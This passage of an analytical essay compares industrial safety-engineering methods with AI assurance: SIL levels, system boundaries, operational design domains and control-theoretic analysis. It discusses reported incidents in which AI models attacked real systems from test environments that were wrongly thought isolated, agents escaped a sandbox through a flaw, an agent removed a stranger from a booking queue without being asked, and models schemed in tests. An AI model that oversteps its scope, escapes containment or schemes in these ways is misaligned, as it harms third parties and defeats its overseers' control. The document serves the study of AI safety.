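The incidents are also an easy case, because a program can enforce "no connection to the outside". The UK AI Security Institute reported a harder one in August 2026, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it access, so the access was not a misconfiguration. A list of approved addresses might have helped, but guarding an AI model that needs the open internet requires judging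 which actions are acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this, accepting that correct behaviour is hard to specify for a language model that does general office work, that checking it will probably need more AI, and that harm can come from a system's capabilities as well as its failures. They still prefer guards because they consider aligning opaque AI models intractable, but they require any AI-based guard to be different in kind from the AI it checks and demonstrably more reliable.

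"Intractable" may be too strong. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, including one in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks updated training may explain some of the improvement. But the rate fell only by a factor of about 2.7, and SIL 1 requires at least 10, so training cannot yet be relied on in place of a barrier.

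Another weakness of this position is that a simple guard protects people only if somebody checks that it is there. The isolation was a very simple guard, yet for months neither company checked that it worked. Engineers who favour guards can reply that the remedy is ordinary practice, which is to name the isolation as a safety measure, make someone responsible for it and test it before every run, for example by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine.

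### Counting the AI and its safeguards as one system

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, begin their questions about AI safety frameworks with "What is the system?" In September 2026, Lu and Bengio (2026) proposed an architecture in *AI Safety* in which the answer depends on the purpose of the assessment and "the assurance boundary is relative". The system under assessment may be an AI model alone, or an agent that includes guardrails and other software. Once engineers add further controls around it, the combination can become the system they assess at the next level up. Engineers do something similar when they treat a vessel and its shutdown function together as new equipment.

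In Lu and Bengio's architecture, the AI system proposes an action. Before the action is carried out, the surrounding software, or harness, collects evidence about its likely consequences, whether anybody has authorised it, and whether its target is the intended one. The harness can then allow the action, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or fall back to a safe alternative. A separate monitor receives copies of the AI system's activity through a one-way channel. It does not question the AI system or change its inputs, because a capable AI system might behave differently if it noticed the monitoring.

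One source of evidence would be the Scientist AI Predictor, a supervisory AI model that Bengio and others have designed. It estimates how likely an action is to cause harm but takes no actions itself. Its developers intend to train it only on how well its estimates fit the evidence, never on what happens after someone acts on them, so training should not reward misleading forecasts.

The best argument for assessing the combination is that incidents often happen only when several weaknesses occur together. Lu and Bengio sort the failures behind recent incidents into those of the AI model, those of the system around it, and those that involve both. In Anthropic's cases, the system failures include the open connection, the late discovery and the attacked organisations' weak passwords. Unclear authority and the failure to stop involve both the model and the system.

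They also describe an ordinary case, which ABC News reported. An Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Without being asked, it removed the person at the front of the queue, and then could not undo it. Someone testing the agent and the booking service separately might have judged the agent competent and the missing check a minor fault.

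A rough calculation shows how the levels combine. Suppose a mistake leaves one test run in 1,000 open to the internet, and an AI model in an open run does serious harm as often as in Anthropic's simulated versions. The table gives the number of harmful runs per 100,000, with and without a check that finds nine out of ten open connections.

| | AI model that does harm in 80% of open runs | AI model that does harm in 30% of open runs |
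|---|---|---|
| No check of the isolation | 80 | 30 |
| Check before each run | 8 | 3 |

The check helps more than the better AI model, and using both helps most. The absolute figures are probably too high, because Anthropic designed the simulated tasks to tempt the AI model out of bounds. Anthropic is also cautious about how well the percentages carry over to the real world. In the tests of the newer AI models, every harmful action followed a correct statement that the environment was simulated.

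Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the barrier fails for reasons unrelated to the AI model. That was true of Anthropic's incidents, where people had left the connection open, but not of the OpenAI case that prompted Anthropic's review, in which AI agents escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. When the AI can defeat the barrier, engineers can't estimate the two rates separately, and a more capable model makes the barrier more likely to fail. This is probably the strongest reason to assess the model and the barrier together.

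The drawback is that a combined assessment can hide a missing part. If Anthropic had assessed "the AI model in an isolated environment", it would probably have found little risk, because everybody thought the environment was isolated. With Lu and Bengio's relative boundary, analysts could respond by assessing the AI model alone first and the combination afterwards, but they would have to repeat the work for every configuration. An assessment of Fable 5 with its classifiers is of very little use for a test in which somebody has switched them off. The architecture is also still a design, and Lu and Bengio report no test of it.

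### Fixing the conditions of use first

A boundary around the equipment does not specify where people will use it or for what purpose. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wants assessors to write this down first. The method comes from automated driving, where an operational design domain describes the conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in fog.

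Khlaaf's list of conditions for AI covers the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, what makes some groups more vulnerable, and the assets at stake. A general-purpose AI model would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

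The proposal follows from a distinction between safety and alignment. If alignment means that an AI system does what people intend, it is a requirement like any other, and a system that meets its requirements can still hurt people. In Khlaaf's driving example, a car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and break the second on every trip.

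The incidents fit this account well. The AI models were instructed to attack a target and find the hidden text, and they kept working on that task throughout. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own. The intended conditions of use were a sealed network with fictional targets, and the exercise stopped meeting them as soon as the machines had a live connection. Nobody had built anything to detect this, so the AI models had to notice it themselves, despite having received false information about where they were.

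Anthropic thinks that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the AI models off the internet. Its later experiments only partly support this. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 did serious harm in most simulated runs even though the task stated the scope. Written conditions seem to work only if something outside the AI model enforces them.

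The obvious objection is that people buy general-purpose AI models because they can do almost anything, and no developer can list all the uses. Khlaaf answers that an overall assessment is therefore impossible but still necessary. In practice, this position would shift much of the work to whoever uses the model for a particular purpose, such as a hospital. A public chatbot would have no convincing assessment. That may be true today, but it does not help a developer decide whether to release one.

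### Looking for unsafe interactions instead

In all of these proposals, analysts still start with a hazardous thing and ask what should surround it. With systems-theoretic methods, they instead treat safety as a matter of control and look for ways that people, machines and organisations can lose control even when every part works as designed. In systems-theoretic process analysis, the best known of these methods, analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. They then identify when it would be dangerous for a controller to give an instruction, withhold it or give it too late.

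In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied this method and two related ones to an AI agent that writes software inside the fictional company that developed it. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based the company's safeguards on what AI developers had published.

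Their control diagram has an oversight team, software engineers, the AI agent and the company's code. The AI agent is a controller, because it changes the code, but people also control it. An analyst using the diagram does not have to decide whether the AI is equipment or protection, the question that made safety training hard to place in the EUC model.

Each of the three methods found a different type of problem:

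- **Reading the published safety frameworks as a design** produced about 50 gaps or points to check. Four important tasks, including pausing the AI system and reporting incidents, had no named person or team to carry them out. The documents named someone who could expand the use of an AI model, but nobody who could cut it back.
- **Analysing the control diagram** identified eight hazards. In one example, the oversight team shuts down the AI agent too late, either because the decision takes too long or because the warning sits in a queue.
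- **Studying normal variation in everyday work** produced four patterns in which good safeguards gradually weaken. Reviewers, for example, read the AI agent's explanation of its code together with the code, so they tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

In another pattern, several safeguards loosen together because the same pressures affect them all. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If busy staff relax every check until it misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get through, although nobody would say that any single check had failed.

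Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that public documents describe how people are supposed to work, not how they actually work, so their four patterns remain unconfirmed possibilities. Other analysts might have drawn a different diagram. Their method also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it does not cover an AI agent that deliberately works around its safeguards. The researchers dropped two other patterns that proved unrealistic or were ordinary software quality problems.

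Their approach accounts for parts of Anthropic's incidents that the EUC model treats as background. Two companies each had a wrong picture of the test environment, and neither had a source of information that would have corrected it. Attacks went on for hours with nobody in a position to stop them. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulation made much the same mistake as a code reviewer who trusts the explanation attached to the code. Carlucci and colleagues wrote about a different use of AI before Anthropic disclosed anything, so they did not tailor their findings to these incidents. However, matching the findings to the incidents afterwards is easier than predicting the incidents would have been.

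Engineers used to IEC 61508 will object that the method produces a long list without priorities, so a company can't use it to decide which item to fix first or how reliable the isolation of a test machine has to be. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left out estimates of likelihood and severity, because figures based on public documents would look more precise than they were. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who can see its records. That is a reasonable answer for outsiders, but it means the method can supplement a calculation of the necessary risk reduction and can't replace it.

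### Whether capability levels are a kind of SIL

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels both require stronger safeguards for AI models with more dangerous abilities. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call these levels a "potential analogue" of the SIL in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

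Feakins and colleagues qualify the comparison, noting that industry standards usually define SILs while the AI levels rest on voluntary commitments, and that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs too. They want standards bodies to develop equivalents for particular AI hazards. They also think AI developers argue for safety too late, by testing a finished model and reporting that nothing bad happened. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, not because they don't crash in tests.

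Khlaaf and Myers West had argued against such levels a year earlier. They object that developers' frameworks neither justify nor quantify their safety targets. For example, a commitment that an AI model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" does not specify how large a catastrophe it covers or how unlikely that catastrophe must be. They also criticise Google DeepMind's framework for using a safety case to set a target, whereas a safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a target already set.

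Their objection seems right about the levels as they stand. Capability levels also differ from SILs because they describe how dangerous an AI model could be, while SILs describe how often a protective function may fail. Suppose a company offers one AI model to 1,000 people and another with the same abilities, and so the same capability level, to 100 million. If the same share of users sends harmful requests, the second AI model's guard faces 100,000 times as many. It would have to be 100,000 times as reliable to let the same number through, which is five steps on a SIL scale that has only four levels.

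Khlaaf and Myers West make the contrast a little too neat, however, when they present the SIL table as an example of risk thresholds. A SIL follows from a tolerable risk that someone has already chosen, and for software it prescribes careful development methods. A capability level that prescribes safeguards without a measured failure rate is fairly similar, but the capability level lacks the earlier step in which someone compares the unprotected risk with a tolerable one.

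Better measurements would not supply that step. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Training the AI model to reason about written safety rules reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests. A safety function that reduced risk by the same factor, more than 10, would count as SIL 1. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many chances to scheme the AI model gets and what it could do with them, and the developers have no agreed figure for either.

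A developer assigns a capability level after testing what an AI model can do, but Anthropic's incidents happened during the tests. An untested model has no level yet, so the developer can't use one to decide how strong the containment for the first test should be. The developer would have to set a provisional level based on the previous model's abilities plus a margin for progress since then, and check that the containment met it before the first run.
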